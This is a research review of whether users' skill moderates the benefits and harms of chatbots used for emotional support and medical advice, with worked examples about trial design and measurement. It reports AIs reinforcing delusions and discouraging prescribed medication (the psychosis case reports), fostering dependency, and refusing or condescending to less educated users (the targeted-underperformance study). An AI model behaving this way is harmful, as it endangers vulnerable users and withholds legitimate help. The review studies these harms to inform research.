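# User skill as a hidden moderator of harm and benefit from conversational AI

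## How an average can hide who is helped and who is harmed

Many people ask chatbots such as ChatGPT for advice and emotional support, and the results differ considerably from person to person. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for support. One participant wrote that AI had explained things "in a way that no other therapist has been able to". Another complained that ChatGPT often forgot what they had told it, and that they then felt worse.

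User skill is one possible explanation for such differences. It covers what a person brings to a chatbot conversation that helps them use it well: knowledge of what AI systems can do and how they fail (AI literacy), the ability to write a good request, knowledge of the subject, experience of therapy, and the habit of treating a reply as output to check rather than as the word of a friend or authority (critical distance). The hypothesis is that people with more skill get more benefit and less harm from the same software, and that evaluations that report one average for everybody do not show this. The two remarks above cannot settle it. The first writer had evidently seen therapists, but nobody knows whether that is why the AI helped them.

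Skill is also different from vulnerability. Users are vulnerable when circumstances such as mental illness, isolation, debt or youth make bad advice or heavy use more damaging to them. A psychiatrist, for example, can be both skilled and vulnerable during a depressive episode.

The answer affects many people. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of a representative sample of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots. One in ten adults, and one in five of those under 30, used them for emotional support. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reported a much higher figure in Britain, 33% of 2,028 adults, but it included companionship and social interaction as well as emotional support, and counted any use in the past year.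 Only 8% used AI for these purposes weekly, and 4% daily.

RAND Corporation researchers found that 19.2% of 12- to 21-year-olds had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, up from 13.1% a year earlier, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Nearly two-thirds of these users had told nobody, according to Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026). If the advice harmed them, a parent or doctor would have had little chance of noticing.

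### One number for many people

A chatbot's effect on a person is Y(1) − Y(0), the difference between how that person would fare with it, Y(1), and without it, Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so researchers give the chatbot to some people at random, withhold it from others, and measure everyone's wellbeing afterwards. They then subtract the mean of the group without the chatbot from the mean of the group with it. The result estimates the average treatment effect, which is the mean of the individual effects. Statisticians call these effects heterogeneous when they differ between people or groups.

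Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's users are skilled and gain 3 points on a wellbeing scale, while the other 20% lose 5. The average effect is

0.80 × 3 + 0.20 × (−5) = +1.4.

A chatbot that gave every single user 1.4 points would produce exactly the same average. Now suppose that a study draws mostly on people who already know chatbots well, as volunteers often do, so that 95% of its sample is skilled. The researchers will report

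0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × (−5) = +2.6,

nearly double the true figure for the chatbot's users, without having made a mistake anywhere in their sums. With a sample that was half skilled and half unskilled they would report −1. Two careful trials of the same chatbot can therefore disagree about whether it does good or harm, purely because they recruited different people. In this example the average stays above zero until the unskilled make up 37.5% of the sample, so a chatbot can harm more than a third of its users and still come out as beneficial.

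Public debate also often focuses on a single number. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, asked 3,488 US adults whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for loneliness. About 39% answered "hurt", 19% "help" and 14% neither, while 27% were not sure. Respondents who thought chatbots help some lonely people and make others lonelier had no way to record that view.

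Some of the same unevenness appears in real data. Of the 202 people surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues, 74.8% found their conversations with AI helpful often or very often, and 3.0% found them harmful that often. The half of the sample who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about the same benefits as the half who had not. But they scored higher on every measure of negative effects, including reliance on the AI and experiences that left them worse off, although one of the differences was borderline. Overall, 54% of participants had seen an AI encourage something harmful, discourage them from talking to other people or reinforce an unfounded belief. Among the 21 who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital that year, the figure was 90.5%.

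Kirk and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which people talked to an AI on weekdays for four weeks. Some used a version that the researchers had adjusted to behave warmly and seek a relationship, and others used a colder one. On average, the warm version made no difference to emotional health. But 23% of participants, across all versions, came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers interpreted as an early sign of dependency. This pattern was somewhat more common with the warm version. The two results do not conflict, because wanting and liking are different outcomes from emotional health. Grouping people by outcome shows only that they responded differently. To predict who is at risk, researchers need a characteristic they can record at the start.

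### Moderators and the things people mistake for them

A moderator is a characteristic, present before use, that the size or direction of the chatbot's effect depends on. In the example above, skill is a moderator because the effect is +3 for people who have it and −5 for people who lack it. *A systematic review of predictors and moderators of treatment response* quotes the standard description from clinical research, that moderators "specify for whom and under what conditions treatment works".

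A moderator is easy to confuse with a predictor, which is associated with better or worse outcomes whether or not the person uses the chatbot. Severe depression, for instance, would predict low wellbeing next month among both chatbot users and everybody else. The invented scores below show why the two are hard to tell apart. They give the wellbeing, on a scale from 0 to 100, of people with and without experience of therapy.

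| | Score with chatbot | Without it, if experience only predicts | Effect | Without it, if experience moderates | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has been in therapy | 63 | 60 | +3 | 60 | +3 |
| Has never been in therapy | 45 | 42 | +3 | 50 | −5 |

Someone who looked only at chatbot users would see 63 against 45 in both cases and might conclude that the chatbot fails people who have never had therapy. That conclusion is wrong in one case, where the chatbot helps them as much as everyone else, and understated in the other, where it harms them. Telling the two cases apart requires the scores of people without the chatbot, because a trait can predict bad outcomes among users without moderating the chatbot's effect.

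The finding about suicidal thoughts has this problem. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed only people who had used AI for support, so we cannot tell how people with suicidal thoughts would have fared that year without it. Some of the harms, such as reliance on a chatbot, cannot occur among non-users. A test of moderation would need either to measure an outcome that users and non-users can both have, such as wellbeing or the strength of suicidal urges, or to compare two different chatbots.

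In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to talk about it with an AI or another person. They then randomly assigned each person, regardless of choice, to a five-minute text chat with an AI or a human stranger. People who had wanted an AI rated the conversation higher on empathy, enjoyment, satisfaction and the wish to continue when they got an AI than when they got a human. People who had wanted a human rated the AI higher only on satisfaction, and only modestly. The AI's replies were about equally empathic in both groups, so the difference was in how people received them.

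Participants expressed a preference before being randomly assigned, and the effect of getting the AI depended on that preference. Preference therefore moderated how people rated a short chat, but this does not show that skill moderates effects on wellbeing. Roughly two-thirds of the participants had chosen the AI, so anyone who averaged over the whole sample would have concluded that AI gives better emotional support than strangers do.

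A mediator, by contrast, arises during use and is part of how the effect comes about. *From Dyads to Groups* (2026) describes an experiment in which people received support from two AI agents at once. When both agents offered the same kind of support, whether comfort or information, people felt less connected, and those who felt less connected judged the support less effective. The feeling of connection is the mediator because the combination of agents affected people's judgement partly through it.

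In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who talked to the relationship-seeking AI came to see it as more of a friend and less of a tool than people who talked to the colder version did. This suggests that a user's critical distance may wear away with use. A questionnaire given at the end of a study would then partly measure the chatbot's effect on people, not just the critical distance they started with. Researchers who want to test critical distance as a moderator have to measure it before the first conversation.

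Distress is an obvious confounder because it influences both whether people use a chatbot and how they fare. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI, and almost half of those in severe psychological distress, used it for help with their mental health. A survey comparing people who seek such help with people who don't may therefore find the help-seekers worse off even if the chatbot does them no harm, because they were already more distressed.

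Random assignment deals with that problem, since distress no longer affects who gets the chatbot, but skill itself is still confounded. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to have spent three years in therapy or to have grown up with computers, and people with such experience differ in other ways too. Gottfried and colleagues found that about three in ten adults under 30 were extremely or very confident in using chatbots, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over. Confidence is only a rough measure of skill, but a difference between confident and unconfident users could easily be partly a difference between young and old. A trial can therefore show that the effect varies with skill without showing that skill is the reason. To find that out, researchers would have to teach the skill to some randomly chosen participants and see whether the chatbot's effect on them changed.

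### How a moderator stays hidden

A moderator can go unnoticed simply because nobody measured it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, pooled 14 randomised trials and found an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. Their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in another similar setting would probably fall, ran from −0.85 to 1.67, which includes both serious harm and very large benefit. They tested three possible reasons for the spread: whether the chatbot was mainly for company or for tasks, whether a human helped with it, and what the comparison group received. Only the first made a clear difference, with social chatbots doing better. None of the three describes the user. The interval reflects differences between trials, which used different chatbots for different problems, so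 it doesn't prove that users' traits matter, but it is wide enough that they could.

Evaluators who grade only a chatbot's replies can also overlook differences between users. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade the safety of the same health and financial advice twice, once without any information about the user and once with the user's profile. For highly vulnerable people, the profile lowered the score from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") on a seven-point scale. The profiles could combine illness, isolation and poverty with low technical literacy, so the drop does not isolate the effect of skill, but it does show how much a safety grade can depend on knowing who the user is.

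A moderator also stays hidden when a study's participants hardly differ in it. Half of the 26 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed recruited students, 20 used people outside clinical care, and only three concentrated on older adults. Not all students are good at using chatbots, but students are more alike in age and schooling than the public is. If a trial has 200 people in each group and 95% of them are skilled, each group contains only ten unskilled people. Even if the researchers measured skill perfectly, a loss of 5 points among those ten would be very hard to distinguish from chance.

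Finally, researchers can measure a trait in a varied sample but not report its interaction with treatment. The interaction is the difference between the treatment effects in the two groups. In the table above, it is 3 − (−5) = 8 points if therapy experience moderates the effect, and 3 − 3 = 0 if it only predicts the outcome. A trial report may list everyone's age, education and experience with AI but give only the overall effect. Or it may note that skilled users did better within the chatbot group, which the table shows can happen in either case. *Personalised psychotherapy in primary care* makes the same point about talking treatments, that only an interaction can show that a trait affects which one works better.

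In *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews*, Pincus, Miles and colleagues (2011) asked a panel of 21 experts what should count as evidence that a trait moderates an effect. The resulting criteria require researchers to measure the trait reliably and validly before randomisation, and to explicitly test the interaction. The test counts as confirmatory rather than exploratory only if it also follows from a theory or earlier evidence that the researchers set out in advance.

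A published null result is also useful if readers can see what the researchers tested. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* reports that digital literacy did not change the link between students' dependence on AI and their anxiety. It suggests that general digital literacy may be too broad a measure, since a person can be good with digital tools and still not recognise an answer that an AI has made up. The study did not test the effect of giving people a chatbot, so it is only indirect evidence against the idea that skill protects users. Null results based on few studies also call for caution. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, a review of trials of mostly older, rule-based systems, notes that some of its analyses may have had too few studies to detect small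 moderator effects.

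## What user skill consists of and how it is measured

Each part of user skill helps in a different way. Suppose a woman who has slept badly for a month asks a chatbot whether she should stop taking her antidepressant. If she is AI literate, she knows that a chatbot can give a confident, well-written answer that is wrong. If she is good at prompting, she mentions the drug, the dose and how long she has taken it, and asks for arguments for and against stopping. With some medical knowledge, she would know that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms. Experience of therapy might help her notice that she really wants permission. With enough critical distance, she will ring her pharmacist before she does anything.

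A user could easily have some of these skills and lack others. A programmer may know exactly how language models work but nothing about antidepressants, and the reverse may be true of a nurse.

### AI literacy

Most researchers measure AI literacy by asking people to rate their own knowledge. *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) introduces a 20-question test of knowledge about generative AI and cites a review that found 13 self-rating questionnaires and only three tests with right and wrong answers. Self-rating is quick and cheap, but it relies on people recognizing the gaps in their knowledge.

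Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers a self-rating questionnaire and a test. The questionnaire asked them to rate statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A typical test question asked which task called for setting a chatbot's "temperature" high, which makes its output more varied. The right answer was brainstorming new costumes for video game characters. The wrong answers were tasks that need accuracy, such as listing the characters' abilities.

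Self-ratings and test scores hardly agreed, with correlations from 0.07 to 0.24 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Even the best self-rating accounted for only about 6% of the variation in a test score (0.24 squared). Measurement error lowers correlations, but a generous correction, based on the study's least reliable scales, would raise the highest one only to about 0.35. The teachers misjudged themselves in both directions. One group of 43 rated themselves highly but scored low, and another group of 59 rated themselves low but scored about average.

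Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, found even less agreement between self-ratings and test scores among 514 German speakers. Scores on their 51-question test had a correlation of 0.04 with self-ratings and 0.58 with scores on questions from two other tests. The second correlation may be slightly inflated because their test borrowed some questions from the same two sources. Test scores did not differ by age, although people over 65 in the Pew survey were far less confident with chatbots than people under 30. This suggests that some older people underrate themselves, but the few older people in the German study's online panel probably knew more about computers than most people their age.

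Poor measurement can hide a moderator. The invented chatbot from the previous section raises skilled users' wellbeing by 3 points and lowers everyone else's by 5. Suppose half of its users are skilled, and researchers use self-ratings to divide users into a "skilled" half and an "unskilled" half. If self-ratings correlate at 0.24 with real skill, and both follow a bell curve, only about 58% of people will land in the correct half. The researchers will find an average effect of about −0.4 in the "skilled" half and −1.6 in the other. The real difference of 8 points shrinks to little more than 1, and most trials would be too small to detect a difference of that size. A null result based on self-ratings is therefore weak evidence that skill doesn't matter.

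Tests can also mismeasure skill. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues object that some GLAT questions cover technical matters such as tokenization, the way a model splits text into pieces, so a low score may only show that someone doesn't know the jargon. Their own question about temperature seems open to the same objection, since a person can know nothing about temperature and still understand that they shouldn't trust a chatbot on drug interactions. Markus and colleagues acknowledge that test questions go out of date as AI changes, and that knowledge often predicts behavior poorly.

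People who know less about AI may be keener to use it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) gave a test of AI knowledge to a representative sample of 1,006 Americans. Those with lower scores had a stronger preference for having an AI rather than a person do a range of tasks. Among undergraduates, those who got ten fewer answers right on a 25-question test were, on average, about half a point more willing, on a five-point scale, to use a chatbot for written assignments. The researchers also asked 36 insurance executives which customers they would target with AI products, and all 36 chose the ones who knew more about AI, which was probably the wrong choice.

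People who knew less about AI thought it less capable and feared it more. But they were also more likely to find it magical, and Tully and colleagues think this explains why they were more interested in using it. The pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. Emotional support does seem to need them, so the people most attracted to a chatbot for that purpose may be those who know least about how it works. This is still a guess. The studies are correlational, and they measured interest in AI and use of it, not how people fared afterwards.

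### Prompting ability and subject knowledge

A chatbot's answer depends heavily on what the user types, and vague requests tend to get generic answers. Jin and colleagues designed their test to cover the use of generative AI as well as knowledge about it. When 83 students did learning tasks with a chatbot's help, their scores on this test predicted their performance better than their own ratings of their proficiency with ChatGPT.

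*The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) also used this test in preference to a confidence scale, and corrected the scores for guessing. The standard correction is

R − W/(C − 1),

where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options per question. Someone who guesses at all 20 questions, with four options each, will get about 5 right and 15 wrong, and so score 5 − 15/3 = 0.

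Even a corrected score shows only that someone can recognise a good answer among four. Writing a good prompt is harder, especially late at night after an argument with a spouse. To measure skill better, researchers might give people a description of a personal problem, have them discuss it with a real chatbot, and score whether they mention the important facts and follow up on answers that don't fit.

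Subject knowledge helps people decide which facts to mention and notice when a reply is wrong. Jin and colleagues treat it as separate from AI literacy, because a student who does badly with a chatbot may simply not know the topic. In medicine the nearest equivalent is health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use information about health. In one common test, the Newest Vital Sign, people read the nutrition label from a tub of ice cream and answer six questions about it. The test measures reading and arithmetic, so a person could get all six right and still not recognise the early signs of mania.

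Chatbots can also supply some of the knowledge that a user lacks. In Cao, Ji and colleagues' *More than Decision Support* (2026), a four-week diary study of 25 patients, participants used chatbots to make sense of medical jargon. Patients who understand little of what their doctor says may have the most to gain from this but also be the least able to spot a mistake. So it isn't obvious in advance which way subject knowledge will moderate a chatbot's effect. The patients in this study had some protection that most users lack, because the researchers told them all at the start that AI was no replacement for medical care.

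### Does competence matter more than the model?

*Exploring the Therapeutic Potential of ChatGPT*, presented at the MIDI 2025 conference, surveyed 234 adult users. According to its abstract (2025), people rated ChatGPT more highly as a source of support if they had higher AI literacy (β = 0.46) or more prompting competence (β = 0.32). The ratings covered empathy, usefulness, trust and safety. A β of 0.46 means that somebody one standard deviation higher in AI literacy gave ratings 0.46 standard deviations higher, on average, with the other predictors held constant. People who rated ChatGPT more highly were also less depressed, anxious and stressed (β = −0.38).

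The abstract concludes that users' competence and critical awareness, "rather than model sophistication, largely determine the emotional value" of these conversations. The reported results do not support this, because participants were rating ChatGPT and the abstract mentions no comparison between models. A study of one chatbot might show that more skilled users benefit more, but it could not show that skill matters more than the model. To test that, researchers would need to assign people with different levels of skill to at least two chatbots and compare how much skill and the choice of chatbot each affect emotional value.

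The outcome is also a problem because the survey counts a high trust rating as a therapeutic quality, although some users trust ChatGPT too much. Everyone answered all the questions at one time, so the lower distress may have come first, and people who feel better may rate the chatbot more highly. Even if literacy improved the ratings and the ratings reduced distress, the combined effect would be 0.46 × (−0.38) = −0.17 standard deviations, which is small. If the survey measured literacy by self-rating, as most do, part of its association with the ratings may come from people who give everything high marks, including themselves. That could also help explain why Tully and colleagues, who used tests, found that people who knew less were more enthusiastic.

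Having received psychological help "modestly moderated" the associations. Because the survey included only users, this shows only that skill and ratings were related somewhat differently in users who had received such help.

### Experience of therapy

Therapy might teach people what good support looks like. In *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in Britain who had diagnoses such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder and had used chatbots for support. Most found them useful for everyday worries, but they would not rely on a chatbot in a crisis, in a socially complicated situation, or for the kind of understanding that a therapist builds over months.

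Purohit and Heuer think that earlier therapy shaped these limits, and some of the remarks suggest how. One man said that a clinician starts with a questionnaire to find out how bad things are, whereas ChatGPT "just goes in kind of blind". Another said that a therapist can return to a subject when the time is right. Someone who had never experienced these things would find it hard to notice that they were missing. But the study did not compare people who had been in therapy with people who hadn't, and plenty of people who have never seen a therapist would also call a doctor in a crisis.

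Many of the limits were also predictions about what people would do. One woman said she would phone her GP if she were actively suicidal, but she also thought a suicidal person might lack the insight to accept that they needed help. The researchers had excluded people with bipolar disorder, schizophrenia and similar conditions, some of whom would probably find it especially hard to keep to such limits.

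Experience of therapy can also lead people to prefer a chatbot. A man of 50 described a former therapist as a "cold fish" and found ChatGPT friendlier. He said he considered it a friend "because I know it'll never lie to me". Researchers who asked only whether he had ever been in therapy would count that experience as a skill.

Such a question would also pick up illness, since people usually start treatment because something is wrong. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of an American medical centre for patients with psychotic disorders whose notes mentioned AI. They identified 28 whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse, and 24 of these had a history of outpatient treatment. So did 16 of the 17 who had used AI for ordinary things such as recipes, and 22 of the 28 who had delusions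 about AI but no documented chatbot use. Past treatment did not distinguish the groups, although they are too small to rule out a difference. Outpatient treatment can also mean a prescription rather than psychotherapy. Researchers would learn more by asking what kind of therapy people had, how long it lasted and what they learned from it, and by measuring symptoms separately.

### Critical distance

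Critical distance is probably the hardest part of user skill to measure, because credulous people don't usually know they are credulous. The questionnaire that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used includes the statement "I am always cautious about the misuse of AI technology". Agreement shows that people consider themselves cautious, and the statement is about misuse in general rather than whether they check what a chatbot tells them.

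Chat logs can be misleading as well. One of the people Purohit and Heuer interviewed liked being able to "kick back" at ChatGPT by saying its advice wasn't what he needed and asking for another answer. In a transcript, that could look like critical distance, but a person who rejects answers until he gets one he likes isn't checking whether they are right. The researchers call this an illusion of control, since people in distress may not steer the conversation anywhere useful. Researchers could measure checking more directly by putting harmless errors in a chatbot's replies and counting how many people question them, look them up or ask somebody else.

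People can understand chatbots well and still lose their critical distance. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) described a woman who came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself, which she could reach through a chatbot. She had hardly slept for days and had been using the chatbot heavily. She had no history of psychosis but several risk factors, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Jutla (2026) points out in a letter about the case, *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility*, that the woman had "extensive experience" with language models and "a firm understanding" of how they work.

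Jutla argues that a text conversation suggests a mind at the other end even to people who know better, and that companies encourage this impression because it keeps customers. On this view, calls for more AI literacy shift the blame from companies to users, much as the gambling industry directed attention to problem gamblers and away from its own practices. A single case is enough to show that AI literacy and critical distance need separate measures, but it can't show that literacy never protects anyone, because well-informed users who avoid harm don't appear in case reports.

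### Skill and vulnerability

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took a large amount of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He slept about five hours in the next six nights and became convinced that his brain had been perfected. ChatGPT told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs a more likely cause of his psychosis than the chatbot, but think the chatbot may have reinforced his delusions.

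He had used AI at home and at work for several years, and he later wrote that this was how he had come to trust it, so his experience may have put him in more danger. Years of use don't prove that he understood AI, but on many questionnaires he would have scored as more skilled than the average user, both before that week and during it. Yet he had become more vulnerable, and by that week he no longer had the critical distance that researchers would have measured a month earlier.

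Other people protected him. His partner and a friend took him to hospital, his family restricted his access to his laptop, and his care plan on the ward included "no ChatGPT". The opposite case would be a man who has never used a chatbot but sleeps well, has no debts and talks most things over with his wife and daughter. If a chatbot gave him bad advice about a difficult colleague, he would probably get a second opinion from them.

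The patient also put the same prompt into a different language model and got a safer answer, a suggestion that he speak to a doctor. This is only one prompt, but the user was the same, so the difference is some evidence against the claim that user competence matters more than the model.

In the population as a whole, skill and vulnerability may well be related, and then researchers can mistake one for the other. Suppose that a chatbot raises wellbeing by 3 points in people who are not vulnerable and lowers it by 5 in people who are, and that skill makes no difference at all. If 20% of skilled users and 60% of unskilled users are vulnerable, the average effects will be

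skilled: 0.80 × 3 + 0.20 × (−5) = +1.4

unskilled: 0.40 × 3 + 0.60 × (−5) = −1.8.

Researchers who recorded only skill would find a 3.2-point difference and might recommend AI literacy lessons, which would help nobody in this example. If they also asked about illness, isolation and debt, they could compare skilled and unskilled people who were equally vulnerable, and would find no difference.

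## How the user shapes the answer and what they take from it

A woman who asks a chatbot whether to stop taking her antidepressant has to mention the facts that matter, the chatbot has to give a good answer for someone like her, and she then has to decide what to do with it. The user's skill could help at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which step fails. For example, developers can make a chatbot ask for missing facts, but that won't help someone who receives sound advice and ignores it.

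Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial that shows where some good advice gets lost. They recruited 1,298 British adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Participants read medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one of the ten, a 20-year-old student gets a severe headache on a Friday night at the cinema. Participants had to choose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions worth considering.

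The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, most often the NHS's. The trial therefore compared chatbots with ordinary web searching, so a chatbot could do worse than the control group and still be better than no help at all.

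Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, while people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a rate of about 48% if chatbot users managed 34.5%. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action. About 43% of answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

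### What people leave out

The table gives the results for relevant conditions at each stage.

| | Model alone named one | Model mentioned one in conversation | Average number in the user's final answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Control group | | | 0.55 to 0.67 |

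On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when the models had the full scenario. Users' final answers included one less often still, by at least another 34 points. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users listed the fewest.

Part of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours answers that list more conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The comparison with the control group is fairer because both groups were people.

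Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message lacked some of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. A user with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Because the sample is small, the true share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%.

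Two people asked GPT-4o about a scenario in which the patient has bleeding around the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of this kind of bleed.

The researchers present the pair as an example of a model responding inconsistently to very similar messages. It also shows how much a small omission can matter, and somebody with more medical knowledge would have been more likely to mention the sudden onset. But a doctor would have asked about it, and the first user got bad advice even on the facts they had given, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can be an emergency however it starts.

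Users' prompting ability also mattered. Several people asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else. Models sometimes focused on a single, barely relevant term, such as "Saudi Arabia", instead of the problem. One model gave a British user part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

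The participants were only playing patients. They had to pick out the important details from a page of text written to include irrelevant ones, whereas a person with gallstones knows where the pain is. Real patients might therefore tell a chatbot more, or they might tell it less because they are frightened or embarrassed, especially about their mental health.

Missing facts can make a diagnosis less accurate even without a confused user. *MedClarify* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B diagnosed written patient cases less accurately when researchers removed one kind of information at a time, such as symptoms or past illnesses.

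Telling a chatbot more does not always help, though. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports on a health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 cases and varied each in 16 ways. In borderline cases, the tool's recommendations changed significantly if the patient's family or friends had played down the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The odds ratio was 11.7, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6. A user who adds "my husband thinks it's nothing" may therefore get worse advice than one who leaves it out.

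### Letting the chatbot ask the questions

Doctors ask patients questions rather than expecting them to know which symptoms are important. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot does better when it asks questions too. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people described their own symptoms to a chatbot in the Fitbit app. The researchers, who worked at Google, randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

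One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. Two asked standard questions from medical training, such as when the problem started and how severe it was, and two chose their own questions. The researchers checked the results against diagnoses that 1,228 participants said they had received from a doctor or other healthcare provider. A chatbot counted as right if its top five suggestions included the participant's diagnosis.

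The versions that interviewed people were 27.57% more accurate, on average, than the one that let users lead. Those that asked standard medical questions were right in 77.51% of cases and those that chose their own questions in 72.07%, but the difference was not significant.

Users don't seem to mind when a chatbot asks them questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a study in which 130 people preferred a chatbot that asked for missing context over the ordinary model it was built from, and found it more helpful and more efficient.

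This suggests that prompting skill matters most when a chatbot leaves users to decide what to tell it. If it asks when the headache started, they don't need to know that this detail is important. Studies could therefore find a large advantage for skilled users when the chatbot rarely asks questions, and hardly any when it interviews them. But Breda and colleagues report an average gain, which doesn't show that unskilled users gained the most. They also scored the chatbot's diagnoses rather than what people did next, and had no group without AI.

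### Answers that depend on who is asking

A user can give a chatbot all the relevant facts and still get a worse answer than somebody else would. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put different short user biographies before the same multiple-choice questions. The biographies varied the user's education, English and country of origin. A language model wrote some of them, and the researchers adapted others from the biographies of real PhD students. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They also ran each model without a biography.

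On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English. On SciQ, Claude did significantly worse for less educated users, GPT-4's small declines could have been due to chance, and the evidence for Llama was weak. The largest drop was for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Country mattered less. GPT-4 and Llama each did about equally well for highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, but Claude did worse for those from Iran.

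Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. The other two models refused these users slightly less often than they did without a biography. The researchers judged 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. Claude declined one question because it seemed outside "your life experiences in your small village". The questions it refused some users but answered correctly for others covered topics including anatomy, drugs and women's health, which people ask chatbots about when they need advice.

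Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may be partly to blame. Developers train models on human ratings, and raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe. Training may also discourage a model from answering people it might mislead. Their experiment tested neither explanation.

The biographies that the language model wrote were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. People also rarely give a chatbot a biography, although chatbots that remember earlier conversations can gather much the same information. The experiment changed only the information the model had about the user. The questions were equally well written for everyone, so poor prompting cannot explain the difference. A skilled user might avoid the penalty by leaving out personal details that are irrelevant to the question, though many personal details do matter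 in a question about symptoms.

These models date from 2023 and 2024. More recent studies have mostly varied how people write, which is a different matter, and some have found much smaller differences. *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to rewrite medical exam questions in the style of different users, keeping every clinical fact. GPT-5.4-mini answered 82.4% correctly when the questions were worded as someone with low health and digital literacy might write them, and 83.4% when it got the original questions plus expert-style instructions to reason carefully. The difference was barely significant (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.9 points) and was the only significant one among several comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

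In Bean and colleagues' trial, by contrast, the models lost 26 points when they had to rely on what users told them. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that plain or clumsy wording does much less damage than leaving out a symptom.

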